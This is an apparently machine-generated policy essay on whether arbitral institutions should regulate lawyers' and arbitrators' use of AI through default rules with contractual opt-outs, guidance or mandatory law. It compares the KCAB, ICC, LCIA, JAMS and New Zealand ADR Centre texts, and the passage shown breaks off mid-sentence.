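# Default rules with contractual opt-outs as a way to govern AI use

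## How a private default rule comes to bind the parties

A default rule applies to a contract or a proceeding unless the parties agree otherwise. For example, the law determines where goods are delivered only if the buyer and seller have not settled it themselves. A mandatory rule applies even if the parties agree otherwise. Legislatures make both kinds of rule, but private bodies can also make default rules and have long done so in commercial arbitration.

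Arbitration is a private alternative to a lawsuit. The parties agree that one or more arbitrators (the tribunal) will decide their dispute, and the decision, called an award, has roughly the force of a court judgment. An arbitral institution is a private body that publishes rules for arbitrations and administers the cases. Lawyers, experts and arbitrators now use AI to search files, translate, summarise and draft. Institutions could respond by adding rules on whether and how people may use AI in performing a contract or conducting a proceeding (AI-use rules) to their rulebooks as defaults, which would apply unless the parties agreed otherwise. Publishers of standard contracts could do the same. The alternatives are guidance that tribunals adopt case by case, a requirement of express consent, and mandatory law.

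The default path has an obvious oddity: it works on people who never negotiated the rule and may never have read it.

### One line, sixty articles

Suppose that in March 2019 a German company agrees to supply sensors to a Korean maker of car parts. One sentence in their contract sends all disputes to arbitration under the International Arbitration Rules of the Korean Commercial Arbitration Board (KCAB). Arbitration institutions publish such sentences for parties to copy. The booklet with KCAB International's *International Arbitration Rules* (2026) has one before Article 1, with blanks underneath for the number of arbitrators, the language, the law governing the arbitration agreement, and the seat, which is the legal home of the arbitration. *Arbitration Clause*, from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in Paris, is also one sentence long, and parties are free to adapt it. The sensor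 companies copied their sentence and did not fill in the blanks.

Article 3.1 of the rules of KCAB International (2026), the Board's international arm, makes the whole rulebook a term of the parties' own agreement once they have agreed in writing to arbitrate under it, except where they have modified it in writing. (The 2016 edition, in force when the two companies signed, has nearly the same article.) Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. One sentence in a contract brings in sixty articles and three appendices, on matters from filing fees to the removal of a slow arbitrator, and these bind a party even if it never read them.

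National law supports this device. Under the model arbitration law of UNCITRAL (2008), the UN's trade law commission, the parties' agreement includes any arbitration rules it refers to, and many countries have based their statutes on that model. Korea reaches the same result through a more general provision. In KCAB International's *Korean Arbitration Act*, an English version of the national statute, Article 20 lets the parties agree on the procedure unless it conflicts with mandatory provisions. The private rulebook in this example is also subject to a public check, because Article 41 requires a designated institution such as the Board to get the approval of the Chief Justice of the Supreme Court to enact or amend its arbitration rules.

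The rulebook also fills in the terms that the companies left out, and the companies have agreed to these terms too, even if they didn't realize it. The seat is Seoul, unless the tribunal finds another place more appropriate. A sole arbitrator hears the case, unless the institution's Court (a panel of arbitration practitioners) refers it to three. The tribunal picks the language. The proceedings are confidential, but the institution may publish the award with the names removed unless the parties explicitly object in time.

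### Agreement over rulebook, law over both

The number of arbitrators shows which rule takes priority. The Korean Act sets the number at three if the parties have not agreed on a number, while the KCAB International rules normally set it at one. The KCAB number prevails because the rules count as the parties' own agreement, and the statutory number applies only where there is no agreement. The UNCITRAL secretariat calls statutory rules of this kind "suppletive rules". If the companies had written "three arbitrators" into their clause, that would ordinarily have overridden the KCAB number. If neither the rules nor the contract covers a point of procedure, Article 17 lets the tribunal decide it, which the tribunal does by procedural order, a binding direction on how to run the case.

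Mandatory law overrides both the rules and the parties' agreement. Under Article 3.2, where one of the rules conflicts with a provision of the applicable law "from which the parties cannot derogate", the law prevails. For the sensor contract that law is the Korean Act, which applies because the companies did not choose a seat and the rules set it in Seoul by default. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim gives the requirement of impartial and independent arbitrators and the equal treatment of the parties as examples of the Act's mandatory provisions. Beyond such provisions, the firm writes, the parties are generally free to settle the procedure. If the two companies had agreed that only the buyer could call witnesses, that term would fail, even though both had knowingly accepted it.

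An opt-out is an agreement or act by which a party leaves a default. An altering rule sets out what the parties must do to opt out, and these requirements vary considerably in strictness. Article 3.1 requires only that the opt-out be in writing. Parties can also change the time limits by written agreement, but once the tribunal is in place they need its approval as well. Silence can also commit a party. A tribunal needs the parties' consent to appoint a secretary, and a party that does not object within a reasonable time has consented.

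Under the expedited procedure, a shorter track for smaller claims, KCAB International gives every case a sole arbitrator. The exception for clauses that promise three covers only agreements from before 2026, so someone who signs today and writes "three arbitrators" may get one if the claim turns out to be small. To guarantee three, the contract has to exclude the expedited procedure by name. This requirement fits badly with Article 3.1, because a party could argue that its written "three" is a modification the article protects. ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026) rule out that argument. Parties who accept them also accept that the expedited provisions take precedence over contrary terms in their own clause, although they can still opt out of those provisions as a whole. The drafter of an AI rule would also have to choose how explicit an opt-out must be. Depending on this altering rule,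 a loose phrase about each side preparing its case as it sees fit might end a duty to disclose AI use or leave it in place.

An opt-in provision applies only if the parties choose it. For example, the ICC's new highly expedited track applies only "when all parties so agree", so it does not apply to two companies that just copy the standard sentence.

### New editions and old contracts

Suppose a dispute arises under the 2019 sensor contract and the supplier files its case in November 2026. Under Article 1.9 of the KCAB International rules, the 2026 edition applies to any arbitration that commences on or after 1 January 2026, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The default therefore depends on the date of the case. The ICC rules work the same way, with a cut-off of 1 June 2026. The UNCITRAL arbitration rules (2013) presume that parties who concluded their agreement after 15 August 2010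 meant the rules in effect on the day the arbitration starts, unless they chose a particular version.

When KCAB International revised its rules, it also changed the terms of older contracts whose clauses named the rules without naming an edition, and nobody had to sign anything again. The justification is that these parties agreed to a set of rules that the institution maintains, and so to whatever version was current when they needed it. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the article that makes the new edition apply is part of the new edition. UNCITRAL's version is more transparent because it explicitly bases the result on the parties' presumed intent. The rule about editions is itself a default, so parties can opt out of it by naming the edition in force on the day they sign.

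Institutions do not use this power fully. The 2026 rules introduced a fast-track procedure for claims of up to KRW 500 million (about US$340,000, according to Pinsent Masons' *New rules set to boost South Korea's reputation in international arbitration*). The award is due within three months of the tribunal's formation, and unless the tribunal decides otherwise, there is no hearing, no witness or expert evidence, and no right to request documents. The procedure applies automatically unless the parties have opted out or their arbitration agreement predates 1 January 2026. The lawyer Kaneko (2026), in *KCAB International Enhances Institutional Governance and Introduces Amended 2026 Arbitration Rules*, attributes the exclusion of older agreements to the procedure's novelty. That makes sense, because people who signed in 2019 could not have opted out of a procedure that did not yet exist.

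The date of the contract does sometimes matter, then. If the German supplier claims KRW 400 million under its 2019 contract, the expedited procedure applies and the award is due in six months, but either side could still insist on three arbitrators if the contract promised them. The same claim under a 2026 contract goes to the fast track. A claim for KRW 2 billion goes to the ordinary procedure under the 2019 contract and to the expedited one under a 2026 contract, because the ceiling for automatic expedition is KRW 500 million for older agreements and KRW 4 billion for newer ones. The ICC's rules also depend on the date of the agreement. Its emergency arbitrator provisions do not apply to agreements from before 2012, and its expedited procedure does not apply to those from before March 2017. For later agreements, the expedited ceiling is US$2 million, US$3 million or US$4 million, depending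 on when the parties signed.

The 2026 rules of KCAB International also introduced a duty to disclose third-party funding, which Kaneko lists among that year's new provisions. The duty applies whenever the parties made their agreement. A party must promptly tell the institution, the tribunal and the other side who is funding its claim or defence. If an investment fund is financing the German supplier's case, the supplier must name the fund, even though the supplier signed seven years before the duty was introduced.

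Judging by the cut-off dates, institutions seem to exempt old contracts from changes that would take away a party's hearing or its choice of arbitrators, but not from new disclosure duties. This is an inference from only two institutions. But a duty to disclose AI use is much more like the funding duty than the fast track. If an institution added one to its next edition without a cut-off date, the duty would apply even to contracts signed before the parties had any chatbot use to disclose.

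### One AI rule, written four ways

AI-use rules deal with five matters:

- permission: whether a party, an expert or an arbitrator may use AI at all, and for which tasks;
- disclosure: who must reveal the use of AI, to whom, and in how much detail;
- checking of output: who must verify the citations, translations and figures that a system produces;
- confidentiality: which systems may receive documents from the case;
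- a ban on delegating the decision: the arbitrators must decide the dispute themselves.

Some existing rules already apply to AI use without mentioning it. KCAB International forbids arbitrators, parties, representatives and experts to disclose documents from the arbitration, unless the parties agree otherwise or the law requires it. A lawyer who pasted the case file into a public chatbot would probably breach that rule. The ICC lets a tribunal appoint a secretary on condition that the tribunal does not delegate its decision-making authority, and it would be strange if the tribunal could delegate that authority to software instead. KCAB International does mention AI explicitly, but only to encourage tribunals to discuss it with the parties.

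Disclosure is the easiest of the five to draft, so it is a good example for comparison. An institution or a legislature could write the duty in the four ways below, which use invented wording.

| Form | Wording | Whom it binds if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Default rule in the institution's rules | "Unless the parties agree otherwise in writing, each party shall disclose its use of AI in preparing evidence and submissions." | Both parties |
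| Opt-in provision in the institution's rules | "Where all parties so agree, each party shall disclose its use of AI in preparing evidence and submissions." | Nobody |
| Guideline in a note from the institution | "Parties should consider disclosing their use of AI in preparing evidence and submissions." | Nobody |
| Mandatory statute at the seat | "Each party shall disclose its use of AI in preparing evidence and submissions. Any agreement to the contrary is void." | Both parties, and they cannot agree their way out |

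The default and the opt-in provision differ only in their opening words, but those words determine which side has to bargain. If the Korean buyer wants disclosure and the German supplier does not, the supplier needs the buyer's signature to escape the duty under the default, while the buyer needs the supplier's signature to create it under the opt-in provision. Either signature is unlikely once a dispute has begun. Leaving an arbitral default usually requires both parties to agree, unlike everyday defaults such as pension enrolment, which a person can leave alone by ticking a box.

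The guideline is soft law, meaning that it binds the parties only if they or a tribunal adopt it. Like the opt-in provision, it leaves both companies free at the start, but the tribunal can change that. After consulting the parties, an ICC tribunal may adopt case management techniques from the ICC's guidance notes if they do not contradict any agreement between the parties, who have undertaken in advance to comply with the tribunal's orders. In a KCAB case, Article 17 gives the tribunal similar discretion on matters the rules do not cover. The supplier could therefore begin the case with no duty to disclose anything, and the tribunal could impose one at the first procedural conference over the supplier's objection.

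The statute binds both companies because of its second sentence. Without that sentence, it might be another default, like the Korean Act's rule of three arbitrators, and the parties could contract around it. Even the mandatory version has a territorial limit, because the Korean Act generally governs arbitrations seated in Korea. Companies that wanted to avoid a Korean disclosure statute could therefore choose another country as the seat, but they would need to think of it when they sign or agree on it later.

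A duty that comes from the rulebook can be enforced. A KCAB tribunal can allocate costs against a party, draw adverse inferences and take further steps to protect the integrity of the case, and a Korean court can set aside an award if the procedure departed from what the parties agreed. But under Article 57, a party that knows of a breach, or ought reasonably to know of it, loses the right to object if it carries on without objecting promptly in writing. If the buyer reads a brief full of citations to nonexistent cases and doesn't object, it may no longer be able to rely on the supplier's duty to disclose.

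## The case for putting AI rules into institutional defaults

One argument for a default is that a single sentence in an arbitration institution's rules can cover many contracts. In 2025 the Singapore International Arbitration Centre (SIAC) took on 886 new matters, the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre received 388 arbitrations, and the Chinese commission CIETAC reported 806 international ones, according to IBA Global Insight's *Arbitration revamped*. Together that is about 2,080 cases, and far more contracts name these institutions, because most contracts never end in a dispute. If SIAC added a sentence on AI to its rules, it would apply to nearly all the contracts that send disputes there. Without it, the lawyers on each deal have to think of AI, draft a clause and persuade the other side to sign.

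Most parties won't write their own AI clause. The sensor companies in the earlier example did not even fill in the blanks for the seat and the number of arbitrators, so they are unlikely to draft an AI clause from scratch. A default covers them anyway, and if it is in the rules when they sign, neither side yet knows whether it will gain from it. By the time a tribunal holds its first conference, each side has a case to win, and a party whose lawyers draft with AI will see a duty to disclose AI use differently from one whose lawyers don't.

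Companies that dislike the default can also agree on a different rule. Two software firms that use AI for everything could remove a duty to disclose it with one line in their contract, which they could not do under a mandatory statute. This option is the main reason to prefer a default to a mandatory law, though how often firms use it is an empirical question.

### Majoritarian and penalty defaults

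Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner worked out the standard theory of how to choose a default in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). The usual view at the time was that the law should fill a gap in a contract with whatever the parties would have agreed on had they discussed it. A rule that gives most parties what they would have chosen is called a majoritarian or "market-mimicking" default; the encyclopedia entry *Contract Law* also uses the second term. Most parties leave such a rule in place and save the cost of bargaining.

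Suppose, for example, that 1,000 contracts use the same rulebook. In 600 of them, both companies want a duty to disclose AI use, and in the other 400, neither does. A pair of companies that dislikes the default would lose $1,000 by keeping it but can write a different term for $300, so they write the term. A default duty to disclose then costs 400 × $300 = $120,000 in total, which is less than the 600 × $300 = $180,000 cost of a default without the duty, because the majority already has the rule it wants.

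Ayres and Gertner pointed out that the majority's rule is not always the best one, because some groups can opt out of a default much more cheaply than others. Suppose the 600 contracts belong to large companies whose lawyers can add a disclosure clause for $100, and the 400 belong to small firms that never read the rules and so bear the $1,000 loss. A default duty to disclose, which the majority prefers, would then cost $400,000, while having no duty would cost $60,000.

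Their more original idea was the penalty default, a rule that at least one party dislikes enough to reveal information or bargain for another term. They reasoned that a contract can have a gap because one side kept quiet on purpose. Their best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late in delivering its broken crankshaft to the engineers who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier could not have foreseen them. If the law had made carriers pay for every loss, a miller with an unusual amount at stake would have had good reason to say nothing, since speaking up would raise the price. The carrier would have charged everyone an average price and taken average care. Under the actual rule, that miller has to tell the carrier about the risk to be covered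 for it, and the carrier can then charge more and take more care with that delivery.

A penalty default can also make the parties give a court information it lacks. American sales law fills in a reasonable price if a contract omits the price, but it does not enforce a contract that omits the quantity. The default quantity is in effect zero, which hardly anyone who signs a sales contract wants, so the rule gets the parties to write down a number that they know and a judge would have to guess.

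### An arbitrator who has to ask

The Canadian law firm Blakes notes in *From Algorithms to Awards* (2026) that discussions of AI in legal work usually focus on the parties and their lawyers. The use of AI by judges and arbitrators is a newer subject, and the penalty default fits best there. Arbitrators know whether they intend to run the submissions through a language model, and the parties usually do not. If the rules permit this, the arbitrator has little reason to mention it. A party that objects has to ask, which means questioning the habits of the person who will decide its case. Saluja and Chatterjee (2026) report in *AI in arbitration and its effect on juniors in law firms* that practitioners at a symposium in August 2026 called for more transparency about tribunals' use of AI.

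If the rules forbid tribunals to use generative AI without the parties' consent, an arbitrator who wants to use it must write to both sides and explain which tool would be used for which task. The parties can then agree, refuse or set conditions. If they receive no request, they can infer that an arbitrator who follows the rules is not using AI. Like the miller, the arbitrator has the information and so has the burden of disclosing it.

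An arbitrator's willingness to ask probably depends on how the fees are set. The LCIA in London pays arbitrators by the hour, while SIAC and the ICC set fees by the value of the dispute, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *LCIA Announces Consultation on Revising Arbitration Rules* (2026). Arbitrators paid by the value of the dispute keep the time AI saves them, so they have a good reason to write the letter. When arbitrators bill by the hour, the savings go to the parties, who may have to raise the matter themselves.

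The analogy with *Hadley* is imperfect. The miller and the carrier could bargain before the shaft left the mill, but the arbitrator needs consent from two companies that have already fallen out. A respondent that wants to delay the case could refuse a harmless request. Violations are also hard to detect, since an arbitrator who breaks the rule at home leaves few traces in the award. The deterrent is the risk to the award itself. Maurer (2026), in *AI = Arbitrators' Intelligence*, argues that courts could set aside or refuse to enforce an award if arbitrators used AI for decision-relevant tasks without the explicit consent of all parties, and cites a Québec judgment of April 2026. If Maurer is right, careful arbitrators should already be asking for consent, and the default would mainly make the requirement clear to less careful ones.

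An institution also has to know enough to pick a good rule. Schwartz and Scott (2020) argue that the people who drafted public default rules for American commerce could not get the local knowledge that efficient rules require, so they fell back on broad standards meant to suit every context. An arbitral institution faces a similar problem. Rigby (2026) reports in *The LCIA's future lies in careful renewal, not wholesale reinvention* that over six years the LCIA administered cases with parties from 161 jurisdictions, under 99 substantive laws. A dispute over secret source code and a dispute over a late ship need different rules on which AI systems may receive the documents. But an institution sees its own cases, and some points hardly vary between trades. For example, no industry benefits from invented citations. This suggests limiting the default to such points and leaving the choice of tools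 to the parties or the tribunal.

### What the existing texts do

Few institutions have gone that far. Lewis Silkin's *AI in arbitration* found in an April 2026 survey that most texts on AI from arbitral bodies are guidance. For example, the guide from the SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm offers flexible guidance "without imposing specific obligations". The ICC's 2026 rules do not mention AI, and Wolters Kluwer's *The New ICC Rules Are Not Silent About Their Own AI Silence* defends that omission.

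The wording can vary widely, as three published texts show. The ADR Centre's *Practice Note*, which took effect on 14 April 2026, covers arbitrations at the New Zealand Dispute Resolution Centre and its sister bodies. KCAB International included a short article on AI (Article 16.5) in its 2026 rules. JAMS (2024), an American provider of arbitration and mediation, published a full set of rules for disputes about AI systems. The table ranks the three texts by how far they restrict the use of AI in a case.

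| Text | Position on AI use if nobody acts | Who must act to change it |
|---|---|---|
| The ADR Centre, section 9 | The tribunal may not use AI to weigh evidence, find facts or determine the outcome | Both parties must expressly agree, and the tribunal must be satisfied that the use is appropriate and lawful |
| KCAB International, Article 16.5 | No restriction specific to AI | The tribunal or a party must raise the subject; then the parties can agree on a rule or the tribunal can order one |
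| JAMS, 2024 rules | No rule on AI use in the proceedings, but detailed rules on evidence about AI systems | Both parties must agree on a different procedure and confirm it in writing |

The New Zealand text is worded as a real default. Its list of forbidden uses also covers evaluating witnesses, drafting procedural directions that materially affect a party's ability to present its case, and generating reasons that the tribunal adopts without full scrutiny. Formatting, proofreading, indexing and a checked timeline of the proceedings need no consent. But an arbitrator who wants to use a model to assess a witness's credibility has to ask the parties, and if they do not reply, the ban stays in place. This altering rule is much stricter than the one KCAB International uses for tribunal secretaries, which treats a party that does not object in time as having consented. An institution could have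 copied that rule for AI, letting a tribunal announce its tool, wait two weeks and go ahead if no party objected.

The practice note is firmly worded, but the ADR Centre describes it as guidance, and it does not override the parties' agreement, the law or "any procedural directions made by the tribunal". The last exception is a problem because section 9 is meant to restrain the tribunal. An arbitrator might argue that a direction allowing AI summaries of the evidence overrides the ban. A party would answer that the specific requirement of express agreement takes priority. That seems the better reading, but the text does not settle the question.

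The consent clause also fits badly with the sentences around it. It apparently lets the parties agree to have AI "determine, recommend, or optimise the outcome" of an issue. But the tribunal must not delegate any aspect of its decision-making, and it should not use AI at all if the output might influence its substantive analysis, so it's unclear what the parties could still consent to.

The ADR Centre chose looser rules for the parties' own use of AI. Parties do not have to disclose routine assistance, but the tribunal may require disclosure where fairness calls for it, for instance if AI generated or materially revised a witness statement. They must also check citations and quotations against the originals. An institution can therefore use different forms for different AI rules. The ADR Centre's short document combines a default ban, a duty to check, a disclosure rule applied at the tribunal's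 discretion and a flat prohibition on delegating the decision.

Article 16.5 of the KCAB International rules is much weaker. It encourages the tribunal to discuss with the parties "the implications and guidelines" for AI use by any party or arbitrator, at the first case management conference or another appropriate stage. The tribunal must hold such a conference, but it breaks no rule if it leaves AI off the agenda. The softer wording looks deliberate. The same edition also encourages people who select arbitrators to give due regard to diversity, whereas a party with outside funding "must" disclose the funder.

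The timing of the revision may explain this. According to an overview on the website of the legal directory Chambers, the revision is the first in ten years and is the work of a committee formed in 2022. If the next edition takes as long, a detailed AI rule written for 2026 would have to last until the mid-2030s.

The neighbouring Article 16.4 is firmer, because it says that in all cases the tribunal "shall seek to determine the extent to which technology shall be used", taking into account any reasoned objection that the technology would impair a party's ability to present its case. Its examples are e-filing and electronic evidence, but the list is open-ended, so the Korean buyer in the sensor dispute could rely on it to ask for a ruling on machine translations of its technical documents. This may stretch the article, since AI has its own paragraph, but the buyer would at least have mandatory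 wording to cite.

The JAMS rules are more demanding, but they are meant for disputes about AI. They do not address the use of AI by lawyers, arbitrators or mediators, as JAMS explains in *Dispute Resolution in the AI Age*. They apply to a JAMS arbitration if the parties choose them, or by default if the dispute is AI-related and nothing prescribes other rules. A bank in a JAMS arbitration over the errors of a fraud-detection system it bought could therefore be subject to these rules without having chosen them.

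That would matter a good deal to the bank. *JAMS Publishes Artificial Intelligence Arbitration Rules, but Are They Fit for Purpose?* (Winter-Barker, 2024) describes the consequences. Only experts may inspect the seller's models and training data, and only in a secured environment that the seller sets up. If the two sides can't agree on the experts, the arbitrator designates them, so the bank cannot simply hire its own. The parties have 75 days from the preliminary conference to finish gathering evidence on the facts, and the hearing starts within 60 days after that, although the arbitrator can change these limits for good cause. A protective order covers confidential material unless the parties agree on another form of order. Garrie (2024), who worked on the rules with Ryan Abbott, also presents such terms as applying unless the parties agree otherwise.

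These rules show that an institution can write detailed AI defaults with real consequences. One of them, Rule 26(b), indirectly restricts the use of public chatbots, much as the KCAB confidentiality rule does. It requires the parties and their counsel to keep all details of the arbitration confidential, with exceptions such as court proceedings over the award.

The rules also show how drafting can go wrong. They define AI as "a machine-based system capable of completing tasks that would otherwise require cognition", and Winter-Barker points out that this might cover ordinary computers. With the same definition, a general duty to disclose AI use could apply to spell-checkers and search engines. Defaults are useful partly because they reach many contracts, but this also means that a drafting error in a default affects many contracts.

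### The revision in London

The London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA) is revising its 2020 rules and must decide whether to address AI in them. It had no official AI code in February 2026, when Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* suggested that parties might borrow from outside frameworks such as the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' guideline. Companies with an LCIA clause that want an AI rule therefore have to agree on one themselves or ask the tribunal for one.

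The LCIA consulted the public from 11 March to 11 May 2026. It accepted submissions from law firms, barristers' chambers, associations, user groups and individuals, and encouraged respondents to propose wording. Charles Russell Speechlys counted thirteen themes, and Rigby listed "AI guardrails" among the topics.

The law firm Linklaters urged the LCIA to address AI in its rules. Under its proposal, the rules would encourage the parties and the tribunal to discuss AI early, and the tribunal could then give binding directions for that case. The firm feared that anything more prescriptive would become outdated and prove inflexible, but it wanted specific text on two points. The rules should make clear that the general duty of confidentiality applies to AI tools, and they should restate that a tribunal must not give up its decision-making function. Linklaters based the second proposal on experience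 with tribunal secretaries, which shows that problems arise when tribunals delegate too much.

Neither provision would create much new law. A lawyer who leaks documents through a chatbot already breaches the LCIA's confidentiality rule, but with an express provision nobody could claim not to have realised it. Linklaters defends its confidentiality proposal on the similar ground that an express mention would flag the issue. In Ayres and Gertner's terms, both are close to pure majoritarian defaults, since few parties would sign a contract that let the arbitrator outsource the decision or the other side leak the file. They would not make an arbitrator reveal anything. Under the Linklaters text, an arbitrator who used AI to summarise witness statements would have to protect the file and make the decision personally, but would not have to tell anyone about the AI unless the tribunal's directions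 required it.

Wade, Prasad and colleagues (2026) took the opposite side in *RPC's submissions on the LCIA Rules Revision Consultation*. Their law firm, RPC, wants the LCIA to avoid overly prescriptive AI procedures and leave the tailoring to party agreement and case management. They are generally wary of opt-outs. They oppose a default fast track, which they would accept only if the parties opted in or the tribunal ordered it after hearing them, and they oppose publishing awards by default with a right to opt out. But they support mandatory disclosure of third-party funders because it helps to manage conflicts of interest. So they accept firm disclosure rules where they see a definite purpose, and anyone proposing a duty to disclose AI use would have to show them one.

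The two firms disagree less than they first appear to, because both would leave most AI questions to the tribunal in each case. They differ on whether the rules should mention AI at all, and perhaps on two sentences about confidentiality and delegation.

Linklaters' concern about outdated rules is reasonable for an institution that revises its rules every six or ten years, but institutions can move faster. JAMS put the first version of its AI rules into effect on 15 April 2024 and a revised version on 14 June. Rule 3 lets JAMS amend them without notice, and each arbitration follows the version in force when it begins, unless the parties have agreed on another. This makes corrections easy, but it also means the parties know even less about what they are agreeing to.

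Kevin Nash, the LCIA's director-general, said that committees would review the submissions and that a second round of feedback would follow later in 2026, with new rules expected in 2027. Linklaters expected the LCIA to publish a draft for that round, but none appears to have been published by early December 2026.

The Australian Centre for International Commercial Arbitration (ACICA) is also revising its rules. ACICA (2026) took comments until 18 May and included AI in its survey, along with subjects such as confidentiality and expedited arbitration. It may well join KCAB International in mentioning AI in its rules, but a survey heading doesn't show what the provision would be. In Belgium, CEPANI's new rules of 1 June 2026 include guidelines that forbid a tribunal to delegate its decision-making power to a secretary. Chambers' *The CEPANI 2026 Arbitration Rules* does not list AI among the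 five main changes, but a Belgian party could make the same argument by analogy as under the ICC's rule on secretaries.

### Whether encouragement counts as a default

Article 16.5 of the KCAB rules supplies no term for parties who have not agreed on one. If the parties and the tribunal never mention AI, the case proceeds as it would have without the article. A skeptic of the default-rule approach could therefore fairly say that the article does not belong in this discussion, and it is not proof that institutions have started to govern AI by default.

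The KCAB rules permit AI use by default. Because they do not restrict it, lawyers and arbitrators may use AI without telling anyone, as long as they respect general duties such as confidentiality and any law that applies. The same is true under the ICC rules and the current LCIA rules. An institution that decides not to regulate AI has therefore still chosen a default, and it is the one that gives people who know about the AI use the least reason to mention it.

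Article 16.5 makes it somewhat easier to replace that default with a different term. A party that wants to ask the arbitrator about AI can cite the article, so the question sounds like routine procedure rather than an accusation. How much this helps depends on how many tribunals hold the discussion, and those that would rather not disclose their own use of AI are the least likely to put it on the agenda.

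A small redraft would turn the article into a real default. It could read: "The Arbitral Tribunal shall discuss the use of AI with the parties at the first case management conference. Unless the parties expressly agree otherwise, no arbitrator shall use AI to assess evidence or draft reasons." The ban would stay in place until both sides agreed to lift it, so an arbitrator who wanted to use AI would have a reason to raise the subject properly.

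The drawback is that one stubborn party could block harmless uses. The ADR Centre deals with this by listing the tasks that need no consent, and an institution that adopted the redraft would need a similar list. Proofreading and indexing are easy to classify, but a summary of forty witness statements is much harder, because deciding what to leave out means starting to weigh the evidence.

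## The case for guidance and case-by-case consent

Opponents of default lists of permitted AI tasks think that institutions should only issue guidance, and that AI norms should bind only when the parties or a tribunal adopt them for a particular dispute. Anyone who writes a default list has to decide, without knowing the case, whether AI may summarize forty witness statements. Opponents would leave that decision to the tribunal that has the statements in front of it.

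Supporters of guidance argue that fixed rules would go out of date too quickly. Wolters Kluwer contrasts a rulebook that an institution revises every five years with a technology that changes every five months. Supporters also argue that cases differ too much for a single rule. If a party submits an old recording as evidence, the other side may need to know whether AI cleaned up the sound. But if a lawyer used AI to rehearse a cross-examination, the other side has no good claim to see the prompts, which would reveal the client's strategy.

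Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *California International Arbitration Week 2024* (2024) reports that some arbitrators began to demand complete disclosure of AI use, which parties found hard to provide. Search engines and online translators also contain AI, and people do not always recognise it.

### What the ICC rules already cover

The ICC chose guidance in 2026. Its new rules do not mention AI, but it has a task force on AI that aims to give arbitrators and parties practical guidance, according to the ICC's *Commission on Arbitration and ADR*. The ICC's invitation (2025) set the first meeting for 7 October 2025. In July 2026 the law firm CMS reported that the task force had launched a survey on how people use AI in arbitration.

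Wolters Kluwer defends the ICC by arguing that five existing articles already govern AI. The articles do contain the wording this argument relies on, but the argument depends heavily on some of them.

Where the ICC rules do not cover an issue, Article 20 applies whatever rules the parties agree on or, failing that, whatever rules the tribunal finds appropriate. The ICC rules do not cover AI, so Article 20 determines who may make an AI rule for the case without supplying one.

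Guidance can reach tribunals through Article 23(2), under which they may adopt techniques from the ICC's guidance notes. The ICC has moved its list of these techniques from the rules to its *Note to Parties and Arbitral Tribunals* (2026). If the task force produces advice on AI, the ICC can add it to the note, and tribunals can turn it into binding orders without any change to the rules. The note currently lists fifteen techniques, from splitting a case into stages to questioning rival experts together, and none of them concerns AI. The note does cite the EU's AI Act, but in a paragraph on personal data.

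The argument is most ambitious on Article 46, which requires the tribunal and the ICC's Court to "make every effort to ensure that the award is enforceable at law" in matters the rules do not expressly cover. Wolters Kluwer infers that an arbitrator who uses generative AI secretly and without checking the output falls short of this standard if that exposes the award to annulment. Annulment is a real risk, since a Québec court annulled an award in 2026 that rested on authorities an AI tool had made up. Wolters Kluwer expects the objection that Article 46 is boilerplate, and answers that it still governs everything the other articles leave out.

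That answer works for checking, since an arbitrator who cites nonexistent cases has hardly made every effort. It works less well for disclosure, because an undisclosed but carefully checked summary might never put the award at risk. Article 46 addresses only the tribunal and the Court, so a party whose brief is full of invented citations does not breach it. For the parties' own use of AI, the argument therefore depends on what the tribunal orders.

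Under Article 37(3), the Court reviews every draft award before the tribunal signs it and considers, "to the extent practicable", whether the award is valid and enforceable. It can require changes to the award's form and point out problems of substance. A reviewer who checks the citations would catch invented ones. But the Court sees only the draft, and it is hard to tell from a fluent draft whether the arbitrator or a language model weighed the evidence.

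These four articles give an ICC tribunal ample power over AI use but very few instructions on how to exercise it. Wolters Kluwer acknowledges this, calling the framework "complete" but "simply empty."

### Three tiers of task

The fifth provision, Article 44, supplies some content by analogy. This is the rule on tribunal secretaries, usually younger lawyers who help with the file but may not take over the decision. The ICC's note adds a list of things a secretary may do, such as legal research, proofreading, checking citations, and drafting procedural orders and the factual parts of an award for the tribunal's review. Wolters Kluwer observes that these provisions sort tasks by function and not by who performs them, which means that they can apply to software as easily as to a person. Three tiers follow:

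- mechanical tasks, such as search, transcription, translation, formatting and looking up a citation in a database, which the arbitrator need not disclose;
- assistive drafting, such as summaries of the record, chronologies and memoranda on the law, which the arbitrator should disclose, verify against the sources and review personally;
- decisional tasks, such as weighing evidence, evaluating arguments and generating the reasons, which the arbitrator may not hand over even if both parties agree.

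The first tier covers finding text, and the second covers composing it. A research tool can do both in response to one query, by retrieving five judgments and then summarising them. The duties therefore apply to each output rather than to the product as a whole, so the summary requires disclosure but the list of judgments does not.

This is more usable than a general duty to "disclose AI", but it has weaknesses. It puts translation in the first tier, although a translation system composes every sentence it produces. If a dispute depends on whether a Korean clause means "shall" or "may", a machine translation can decide the case, and by Wolters Kluwer's own test it belongs in the second tier.

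The ICC's note also falls a little short of supporting the argument. Wolters Kluwer reads it as obliging the tribunal to review the file and draft its own decisions. Under the note, however, a secretary's help does not release the tribunal from its duty to review the file personally "and/or" draft its decisions itself. An arbitrator could argue from "and/or" that reviewing the file is enough and that someone else may write the first draft. The duty to disclose second-tier work also extends the existing requirements for secretaries. The rules require the tribunal to consult the parties before it appoints a secretary, and the note calls for sending them the candidate's CV and a signed statement of independence. Software has neither, so a tribunal has to decide what to disclose instead. The tool's name and version seem a reasonable start.

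None of this binds ICC arbitrators. Wolters Kluwer recommends writing the test into the first procedural order, but until a tribunal does so, the tiers are one author's reading of provisions about human assistants. Supporters of guidance would see no harm in that, because a tribunal that thinks translation belongs in the second tier can move it there.

### Four sets of guidelines

Tribunals can choose from several ready-made texts. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC), a Californian non-profit, released an early one, the draft *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Arbitration* (2023), for comment that August. The draft offered two versions of the guideline on disclosure, and reviewers could also reject both. According to Freshfields' *AI and arbitration*, some reviewers saw a disclosure duty as basic procedural fairness, while others feared it would lead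 to expensive side disputes and create a new way to delay a case.

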